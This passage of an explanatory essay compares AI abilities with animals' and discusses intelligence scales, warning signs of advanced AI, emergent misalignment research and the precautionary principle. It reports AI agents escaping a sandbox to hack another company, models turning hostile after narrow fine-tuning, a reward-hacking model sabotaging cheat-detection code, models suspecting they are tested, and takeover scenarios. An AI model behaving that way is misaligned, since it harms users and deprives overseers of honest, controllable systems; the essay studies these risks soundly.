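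*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2019) distinguishes two ways of studying what animals can do. Comparative psychologists run controlled experiments, for example to test whether an animal remembers food that it can no longer see. Ethologists watch animals in their natural surroundings. A feral cat hunts, hides from dogs, finds shelter and raises kittens without anyone setting it a task. A machine might pass every experiment that a cat passes and still be unable to survive a day on its own. LeCun's comparison is mostly about this broad competence, which no AI system comes close to, but most of the measurements come from experiments.

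### The Animal-AI tests

Beyret and colleagues built Animal-AI, a video game that recreates experiments from animal psychology. The player steers a ball around a walled arena to collect green and yellow spheres, which stand for food, while avoiding red spheres and red patches of floor. The score falls over time, which rewards going straight to the food. The 900 tasks are divided into ten levels. The first level only requires the player to reach the food. Level 3 adds walls, ramps and tunnels, level 8 tests whether the player remembers objects that have gone out of sight, and level 10 requires the use of tools.

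More than 60 entrants competed in 2019 to write programs that could solve these tasks without seeing them in advance. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which presents a later simulator based on the same idea, calls the results disappointing. The best programs did significantly worse than a child in seven of the ten categories. The exceptions were reaching food, judging quantities, and "internal modelling", in which the lights can go out and the player has to remember the layout.

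*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three general-purpose language models that, unlike those programs, had not trained for the game: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands to move forward, turn, or think aloud. The models attempted 40 tasks, four from each level, three times each. The study compared their results with those of 59 children aged six to ten, who had played the same 40 tasks, and with those of the ten best programs from the competition.

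The models completed some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2 and had occasional successes in levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored close to zero on most of the harder levels. They never beat the competition programs. The children did better at every level, although their scores varied enough to overlap with the models' at four levels. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models a worked example before the three easiest levels. The example made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved enough on level 3 to match the weaker children.

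The controls made the game harder for the models than for the children. A model saw a new picture only after finishing a series of movements, so it could miss food beside it if it turned all the way around. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, and it started each task with no memory of the others. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty with steering may have hidden what the models understood on some tasks. These models are also more than two years old.

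The Animal-AI tests included no cats, which is a larger problem for LeCun's argument. The models did worse than schoolchildren, but cats might also do badly on the tool-use level. The psychologists Emma Whitt, Britta Osthaus and colleagues found in 2009 that cats would pull a string to get food, but could not reliably choose the right string when only one of two had food attached. The Animal-AI results are good evidence that the language models of 2024 were poor at moving around a simple physical world, but they do not establish which animal those models resembled.

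### Language models in a robot body

AI systems' physical skills have improved a good deal since then. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports how they performed on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

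GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. The models did worse at picking things up. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

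A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the language models did not have to. Anthropic's researchers had tested that ability in the summer, and *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model could get a simulated G1 up from the floor even once. Controlling the joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers had to pause the simulation while the models computed their next command, whereas a cat lands on its feet by adjusting its body in real time.

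The result also depends on how long the job is. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test made up of whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. None of the nine models tested completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated robot body. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that the testers had cut out of longer jobs and set up in advance.

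LeCun is still right about fast, dexterous movement, but much less so about the rest of his list. Models now reason and plan well enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they can carry notes from one session to the next, a clumsy but useful form of persistent memory. They have also improved at learning in unfamiliar settings, where LeCun said in 2023 that no system could rival a cat. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard version. The puzzles are more closed and predictable than a street, so these scores don't show whether the model could learn what a cat learns by exploring. But "dumber than a cat" is no longer accurate, because current models are behind a cat in some abilities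 and far ahead of it in others.

### Does being below a cat make a system safe?

Even if LeCun were right on all four counts, AI could still pose a safety problem, because most of the harms in the previous section require few of a cat's abilities, and some require none. The program that proposed 40,000 poisons had no model of the physical world beyond its molecules, and a person would have had to do the physical work. Breaking into a network takes reasoning and planning, but it doesn't require handling physical objects.

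The hacking of Hugging Face is awkward for LeCun because systems he considers less intelligent than a cat broke into another company's computers. He may well be correct that the agents followed their instructions and escaped from a badly built sandbox. He calls such incidents "totally preventable", but someone still has to prevent them, and repairing a sandbox is safety work even if LeCun would rather call it ordinary engineering.

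AI systems sometimes cause harm because they lack an ability. In an extra test, Artificial Analysis told nine models that the dish for the dishwasher was breakable, and seven of them broke it at least once. A robot that could judge how hard to press as well as a cat can would be less likely to break dishes or hurt people.

The comparison is a stronger argument against fears that AI will permanently escape human control. To operate without people, an AI would have to keep its data centres powered and replace broken parts, and a machine that cannot load a dishwasher cannot do that work. It might pay or trick people into doing it, but it would then depend on them to continue. Poor physical skill is therefore a real obstacle to permanent takeover, but only while robots remain clumsy.

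Cats are a poor example of a harmless animal. People have carried them to islands all over the world, where, without human-level intelligence, they have helped drive dozens of species of birds and mammals to extinction.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

LeCun's 2023 post suggests that AI must surpass cats and dogs in intelligence before it can match people. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had rejected such a ranking in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a cat and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence of a correct order. Squirrels, for example, remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but are less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept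 and that fears of superhuman AI rest on a myth.

The difficulty can be put mathematically. Write each creature's abilities as a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking. A is at least as capable as B, beyond dispute, only if

Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every ability i

A cat and a language model don't meet this condition in either order, because each is better than the other at something. Ranking them requires weighting their abilities, and different weights can reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel made the same complaint about "human-level". Benchmark rankings can likewise depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on tasks that called for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot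 models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a couple more tasks of the kind it was weak at might have put another model on top.

Kelly and LeCun are both sceptical of AI risk, but Kelly's objection weakens LeCun's argument. If intelligence is not a single scale, AI does not have to match a cat before it can match humans at some tasks. LeCun can reply that his argument requires only that human-level intelligence builds on an understanding of the physical world. That is a reasonable claim about intelligence as a whole. But machines reached the top level in mathematics before they could handle laundry, so the claim is a weak basis for predicting which human abilities they will match first.

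Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are then not smarter than chimpanzees, but Russell remarks that this is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because people allow it. People gained power over other species without being better than them at everything. Later experiments suggest that people can match chimpanzees at such memory tasks with practice, but Kelly's own example of squirrels supports the same point.

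Russell's reply shows that the lack of a single scale of intelligence does not mean AI poses no danger. It does not show that such a scale exists, and Kelly's observation about animals still looks correct. Together, the two arguments suggest that ranking a machine's overall intelligence above or below a cat's, even if someone could calculate the rank, would be a poor guide to how dangerous the machine is.

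### Safety work on a design that nobody has

LeCun's point about engineering still holds. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal of the cabin. An engineer in 1925 could not have tested for that fault because no such cabin existed.

The same could happen to current work on AI control. One way to supervise a language model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to French Tech Journal, AMI Labs' models instead learn an abstract representation of a video and make their predictions within it. If the first machines to surpass people are of this kind, there may be no written reasoning to read, and years of research on reading it may be useless for controlling them.

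How much effort would be wasted depends on whether LeCun is right that language models are a dead end. If he is wrong, an early version of the design already exists, and his own account of how engineers make machines safe implies that now is the time to look for its faults. His company is already considering safety too. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes its stated aim of building systems that are "controllable and safe".

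Some safety work also carries over from one design to the next. In the 1920s, aircraft were slow and propeller-driven, and fatal crashes were common. A 1926 US law had the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The law's drafters did not know how to build a jet, but all three practices were still in use when jets arrived.

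## What weaker systems reveal about stronger ones

A weak system can help people prepare for a strong one in two ways. Its abilities may indicate how much time remains before the strong one arrives, and its faults may resemble its successors' faults, which would let people practise on a system that can't do them much harm. A weak system may help in one way but not the other. If the warning came only a week before the danger, people would have no time to start research, but research already done on small models might still work. Decades of warning would be little use if no lesson from weak systems applied to strong ones.

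### How far it is from a mouse to a person

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), thinks most people misjudge the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein, whom they picture at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. In a TED talk excerpt published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, he starts the scale at zero instead. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. He thinks it would pass the greatest living physicists "a few moments later".

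*What is superintelligence?* (2016) illustrates the idea with hypothetical dates. Computers match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035 and the least intelligent people in 2050. If people differ as little in intelligence as Bostrom believes, computers then match the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and are far beyond him by 2060. Anyone who waited until computers matched the average person before worrying would have one year before they matched Einstein and six before superintelligence. If computers instead took another fifty years after 2050 to match Einstein, society could safely wait for human-level machines before worrying.

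The same squeeze shows up in arithmetic if brain size stands in for ability. A person has about 86 billion neurons. If a machine has the equivalent of n neurons and n doubles at a steady rate, then

doublings left = log₂(86 billion ÷ n)

| Animal | Neurons | Doublings left to human level | Lead time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 1 million | 16.4 | about 16 years |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 10.3 | about 10 years |
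| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 1.6 | about 19 months |

A machine on a par with a chimpanzee would alarm far more people than one on a par with a mouse, but it would leave them less than a fifth as much time to prepare for human-level AI. If preparation takes five years and the machine's neuron count doubles every year, work would have to begin when the count reached 86 billion (the human figure) ÷ 2⁵, or about 2.7 billion, a tenth of a chimpanzee's count.

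All of this depends on the machine's neuron count doubling at a steady rate. If it gained a fixed number of neurons each year instead, the last stretch, from chimpanzee to person, would take the longest, since a chimpanzee has about 28 billion more neurons than a mouse and a person has 58 billion more than a chimpanzee. The same ambiguity appears in Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It uses the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to person by ratio (fivefold against threefold) but smaller by subtraction (2 points against 5), and facts about brains don't determine which comparison is right for AI.

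Neuron count is a poor proxy for ability, and elephants are not the only counterexample. The long-finned pilot whale has more neurons than a person does in the neocortex, the part of the brain that people use for language and planning. The tiny wasp *Megaphragma mymaripenne* flies with 7,400 neurons, under 1% of a honeybee's. A newborn baby has roughly as many neurons as its parents but can do very little. Software has no neurons, so someone has to choose a conversion before adding any AI system to the table. The example illustrates how exponential growth shortens lead time, but it can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability.

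Bostrom (2000) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, assuming that computer speed would keep doubling at least every two years. Fourteen years after matching people, machines would then think more than a hundred times faster than people do, since 2⁷ = 128. He inferred that the period of rough equality would probably be brief. But fourteen years is much longer than a few moments, and thinking faster would not by itself improve a machine's judgment. Bostrom granted that software improvements might bring diminishing returns, and he saw no clear way to predict whether they would.

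### What happened in games

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, investigated how quickly machines have crossed the human range. According to Slate Star Codex, she found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for most of their history, but much more abruptly at the end. In 1997, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

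*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) explains why AI wouldn't necessarily cross the range of human intelligence quickly, even though the brains of a dull person and a genius are nearly identical compared with a mouse's. Bostrom's picture seems to predict a quick crossing because of that similarity. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's work could make one of those fast, but someone who had just built a first car from scratch, and got it up to two miles an hour, might be two centuries away from a rocket car. Much of the variation in human intelligence may likewise come from harmful mutations in a design that is already good. If so, the small difference between two human brains doesn't show how hard it is to design the better one.

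Grace's objection defeats the argument from similar brains, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. She bases that claim on the historical record, but progress in Go was gradual for fifty years and then very fast for six months.

Alexander offers another explanation for slow crossings. A program may spend decades far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall results happen to fall within the human range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider, make a related point about whole systems. Even if intelligence could be put on one scale, a system whose total matched a person's could have quite different strengths and weaknesses from any person. Superhuman machines might therefore arrive before anyone sees a machine that resembles a human being.

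### A measured rise

Testing AI systems on real work allows a comparison with humans that doesn't rely on comparisons with brains. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and simple games. Half of them had taken a professional more than eleven hours. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what the professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The index therefore tests for human-level performance, but only on jobs that people can do at a computer.

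The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The second score is 16.5 times the first, or about four doublings in just over a year. Someone who assumed one doubling a year from the first score would have expected about 5% by then, and 40% only in 2029.

This rate can't last, because a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it nears 100%. The remaining projects may also be the hardest. And the index doesn't measure danger, since an agent can draw good floor plans without being dangerous. But anyone who took 2.5% as proof that agents were hopeless at paid work, and so as a reason to put off thinking about them, was wrong within about a year. Anthropic's table also gave about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so someone following only one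 of those would have seen a rise about half as large.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

A rising score is a useful early warning only if people act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no sign short of AGI itself will persuade everyone that it is time to act. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended to be unconcerned.

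Yudkowsky takes this to mean that people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish leaving.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI will produce warning signs but no clear alarm. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Researchers also tend to estimate the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with present tools, although tools improve. When Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter about this progress, the most common guess was that one graduate student could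 do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years before. And when a machine reaches a milestone, observers can always decide that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess.

At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a word like "it" refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%. The dishwasher task was a much safer choice, because language models still handled dishes badly in November 2026.

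In a survey he cites, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do all human work. Their combined estimate for a 50% chance was 121 years when the question was about every occupation, but 44 years when it was about every task. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had already given dates for a series of easier ones, which may have pushed their last answer later. Either way, these were not carefully thought-out forecasts.

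The stories about Wright and Fermi are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that soon arrived. He acknowledges that people also called flight decades away when it really was, but he claims that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. A commenter on the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Earlier rolls give no warning of when that will happen, so the expected number of rolls left is always 20, even just before the last one.

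AI progress is only partly like that. Anyone could see the *Remote Labor Index* rise. But Yudkowsky's prediction about how people would react to milestones has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a question-and-answer page, notes that many people once expected Go, the Turing test or machine-made art to signal AGI, but each came without agreement that AGI was near. It suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI has since reached the gold-medal standard too. Musk and LeCun still disagreed even after the Riemann proof.

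### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agrees that people underreact to danger when others are watching, but doubts that they need an alarm to get over it. She notes that people often fail to act on real fire alarms. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, a group stayed in the room while an actual alarm rang. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had been reluctant to leave before they had finished or paid. Grace allows that the alarm may have sounded too late to save them.

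Grace argues that concern builds gradually. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. She compares this to a society that believes the world is flat, where argument and evidence can change people's minds over time without a single event that proves to everyone at once that it is round. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. So while Yudkowsky tells people to act now because no alarm will come, Grace tells them to correct for their own bias towards seeming calm and to make it less embarrassing for others to voice concern.

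Recent events fit Grace's account better than total paralysis. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without waiting for anyone to agree about AGI, and Pachocki called for a cap on development after the Riemann proof. But Grace admits that the gradual process doesn't look obviously adequate, and that depends on its speed. Yudkowsky could still be right about the outcome even if he is wrong about fire alarms. If concern takes ten years to build and the danger arrives in five, people will be worried but unprepared.

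### Choosing the signs beforehand

If every milestone is open to dispute once a machine has reached it, people could name the ones that count before that happens. Etzioni tried this in a 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called the signs canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air, and proposed four:

- an AI that formulates its own learning problems, deciding what it needs to learn and how;
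- cars that drive themselves as well as people do;
- an AI doctor that can interview patients and handle complications, as well as read scans;
- a limited Turing test, in which an assistant such as Alexa holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He thought all four were a long way off and wrote that once one collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

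*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a passage-by-passage reply to his article, accepts that his canaries would be real warning signs but disputes that they would leave "ample time" to prepare. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already have most of what human-level intelligence requires, so human-level AI would probably follow soon after. Etzioni chose signs impressive enough to convince sceptics, and such signs come late. The reply compares him to someone who wants to fund disease control only after a local epidemic has begun to spread. Etzioni didn't estimate how long preparation would take or how much time his canaries would leave for it, and without both estimates there is no basis for calling the time ample.

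Etzioni's conversational canary, one of his early warning signs, has clearly appeared. In 2020 Alexa could not work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the suitcase, and current models can discuss almost anything at length. People still dispute whether driverless cars count yet, as the replies to LeCun showed. Etzioni didn't count the full Turing test as a canary, because he thought a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, but researchers still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, so naming a sign in advance evidently doesn't commit people to accepting it later.

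A list like Etzioni's also depends on one person's intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to find signs. Organisers pick an event that worries them and ask a wide range of experts what still stands in its way. Each obstacle becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would make B easier. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, because reaching it would make many others easier, or if it is a bottleneck for something important.

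One example is voter manipulation. People who run online political campaigns might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Better language skills would remove that obstacle, so experts would map the steps towards those skills and identify the pivotal ones, such as detecting a person's mood from text. Another example is AI that performs like an average adult on economically useful mental tasks. Interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience produced three candidates for pivotal steps: representing the parts of a situation separately so that they can be recombined, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that are not visible, such as another person's intentions.

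Cremer and Whittlestone drew that map themselves and call it far from definitive. They would rather follow some signs that turn out to mean nothing than miss one that matters, and they acknowledge that a good map of what AI lacks could help people build the missing capabilities. They also assume some delay between a canary and what it warns of, and Bostrom and Grace disagree about that assumption.

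Their method has a large advantage over Etzioni's list because it works for a particular harm. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the canary for flexible memory had arguably not yet been triggered in 2025. Yet within a year Anthropic had a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. Anyone worried about hacking needed a map of the steps towards it and a rule about who must do what when a model completes one.

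### Faults that appear in small systems

Researchers can study how weak systems go wrong, whether or not those systems give enough warning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained small agents to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, an agent had to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for the wrong goal.

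The agent missed the coin because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Putting the coin in a random place in even 2% of the levels made the agent miss it much less often. But someone has to notice the ambiguity before they can fix it this way, which is easy in a game with one coin and much harder across everything a general-purpose model learns.

These agents could only play games, but the cause of their failure has no obvious connection with size. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it examples in which an assistant asked for the values of two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask questions first, rather than to ask only for missing values.

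In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model never did. The hostile answers disappeared in a control experiment where the code was equally insecure but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the hostility came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not from the insecure code alone.

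In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) sought to reproduce this effect in models small enough for anyone to study. They trained models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored under 30 for alignment and over 50 for coherence. The most affected models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while more than 99% of their answers were coherent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code had given misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and 67% of its answers were coherent.

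The effect was weaker in the smallest models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 8% of the time, but nearly a third of what it wrote was incoherent. A model with a billion parameters is more useful to study, because it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time and 95% of its answers were coherent. Models of this size run on an ordinary computer, so a student can repeat the experiment in an afternoon and examine the network for the cause.

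Research suggests that the same phenomenon occurs in larger systems. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that largely controlled the effect, and could restore good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Later that year, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model also misbehaved in other ways, and when researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. This resembles the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a legitimate reason for the bad code removed the hostility. It is perhaps the best example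 so far of a finding that led to a remedy in a more realistic setting.

### Whether remedies carry over too

Optimists also cite weaker systems as evidence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the values a system learns needn't exactly match the ones its trainers intended, since people's values differ somewhat and they mostly get along. She points out that programs trained on many photographs of faces hardly ever generate one without a nose, though a child drawing from memory might leave it out. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the difference between its values and the intended ones may be small enough.

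Grace names two things that could make d large: too few training examples, and a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values. CoinRun suggests another difficulty, because the agent behaved perfectly in training and measuring d there would have given zero. Emergent misalignment reports that a model can have acceptable values and lose them after a small amount of the wrong training. Neither result refutes Grace, because more varied training fixes the coin problem, and she recommends more data. But a system that pretends to share its trainers' values would be able to hide its flaws, unlike a program that draws a bad face.

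Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that a method that works on weak systems will probably fail on dangerous ones, because becoming much more intelligent changes a system's situation too much. Weak systems can't seize control, so those that would if given the chance behave exactly like those that never would. The difference appears only when a system is strong enough to succeed, and by then a failure could kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to succeed on their first attempt with a dangerous system, using methods they had tested only where failure was harmless. LeCun's turbojet analogy also implies that early safety work won't transfer, though he concludes that people can relax.

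Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that people must get the first dangerous system right, but argued that they can learn from failures before then. Similarly, engineers test parts of a rocket on the ground even though the first crewed launch has to work. The evidence favors his position, since researchers have learned things from small models that hold for large ones.

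Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger about remedies than about faults. Checking a large model for a fault found in a small one takes little effort, and at worst that effort is wasted. But a remedy that works on a small model has to be tested again on a large one, and a good result may mean only that the model behaves well in tests. Anthropic saw a mild form of this problem in its experiment on cheating, where ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but it kept misbehaving in longer tasks. Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation.

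How quickly AI improves determines how much stronger a new model will be than the ones a remedy was tested on. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can test a remedy on one that is nearly as capable as the next and find out where it starts to fail. If ability jumps, they have to rely on a remedy tested only on much weaker models, with less time to notice that it has stopped working.

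## When a possible harm justifies acting early

If people wait until they are sure that a warning sign was genuine, a precaution may do much less good than it would have done earlier. But if they act on every sign, they will take many unnecessary precautions. Regulators of chemicals, food and medicines have faced this problem for decades, and much of their debate has been about the precautionary principle, which at its simplest is the advice "better safe than sorry".

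### Weak and strong precaution

In its weak form, the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, applies this only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and only to cost-effective measures. Under the weak form, a government could not reject a cheap safeguard on an AI model just because nobody had proved the model dangerous. The strong form prohibits anyone from going ahead with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe, so a company could not release an AI model until it had proved the model safe.

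The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism, but a useful one because some people do demand certainty. For example, nearly a fifth of Americans told pollsters that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

He rejects the strong form because it forbids everything. Every precaution carries its own risks, and so does doing nothing. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release illustrates this. Releasing a model that can break into computers might help attackers, but withholding it might mean that an attacker later finds a flaw in a hospital's systems that the model would have found first. Nobody could have proved either choice safe, so the strong form would have ruled out both.

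Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than missed gains, and they notice the dangers that come easily to mind. For example, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. With AI, most people can picture a robot uprising, but few think of the patients who would die if limits on AI delayed a drug by five years.

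Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form is a rule about who has to produce the evidence. It requires firms to research a product's dangers before anyone gets hurt, but not to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Drug companies already work under a rule like this. Such a rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because a drug has a dose and a list of diseases it treats, whereas nobody can list everything people will do with the model. Sunstein himself remarks that everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show.

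### Proportional precautions

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the critics' case as a dilemma in which the weak form of the principle is too obvious to be useful and the strong form contradicts itself. Some defenders respond by requiring a minimum level of evidence, so that nobody has to act on a wild guess. Steel points out that evidence for a precaution's side effects can also meet that minimum, and then the strong form still contradicts itself. He thinks the solution is proportionality, meaning that the precaution has to fit the danger.

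A review of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that each version of the principle combines a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a recommended precaution. Steel requires consistency, meaning that the harm and evidence that justify a precaution must not also count against it. He also requires efficiency, which means choosing the consistent precaution with the least harmful side effects.

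A rule might call for a halt to AI development whenever there is a plausible chance of mass death. The rule is inconsistent if a halt could plausibly cause mass death too, by delaying a vaccine for the next pandemic. If the rule instead called for companies to test, before releasing a model, whether it helps people make pathogens, it would avoid this inconsistency, because a few weeks of testing could hardly kill millions.

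Sunstein would also match the response to the strength of the evidence. He suggests that weak evidence might justify further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify publicly disclosing the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. But neither his approach nor Steel's settles how great a burden a precaution may impose, or whether to take it now or wait for better evidence.

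### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a hazard has probability p of being real and would do harm H if it is. A precaution costs C whether people take it now or later, but it prevents a share e₁ of the harm if they take it now and a share e₂ if they take it later. Suppose also that people who wait will learn whether the hazard is real before any harm occurs, and that if it is, the precaution will still be worth its cost.

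People who act now pay C whether or not the hazard is real. People who wait pay C only if it is real, but they may then suffer more of the harm. On average:

cost of acting now = C + p(1 − e₁)H

cost of waiting = pC + p(1 − e₂)H

Acting now is therefore better when

p(e₁ − e₂)H > (1 − p)C

The left side is the average extra harm that early action prevents, and the right side is the average amount that people waste on a precaution against a hazard that isn't real.

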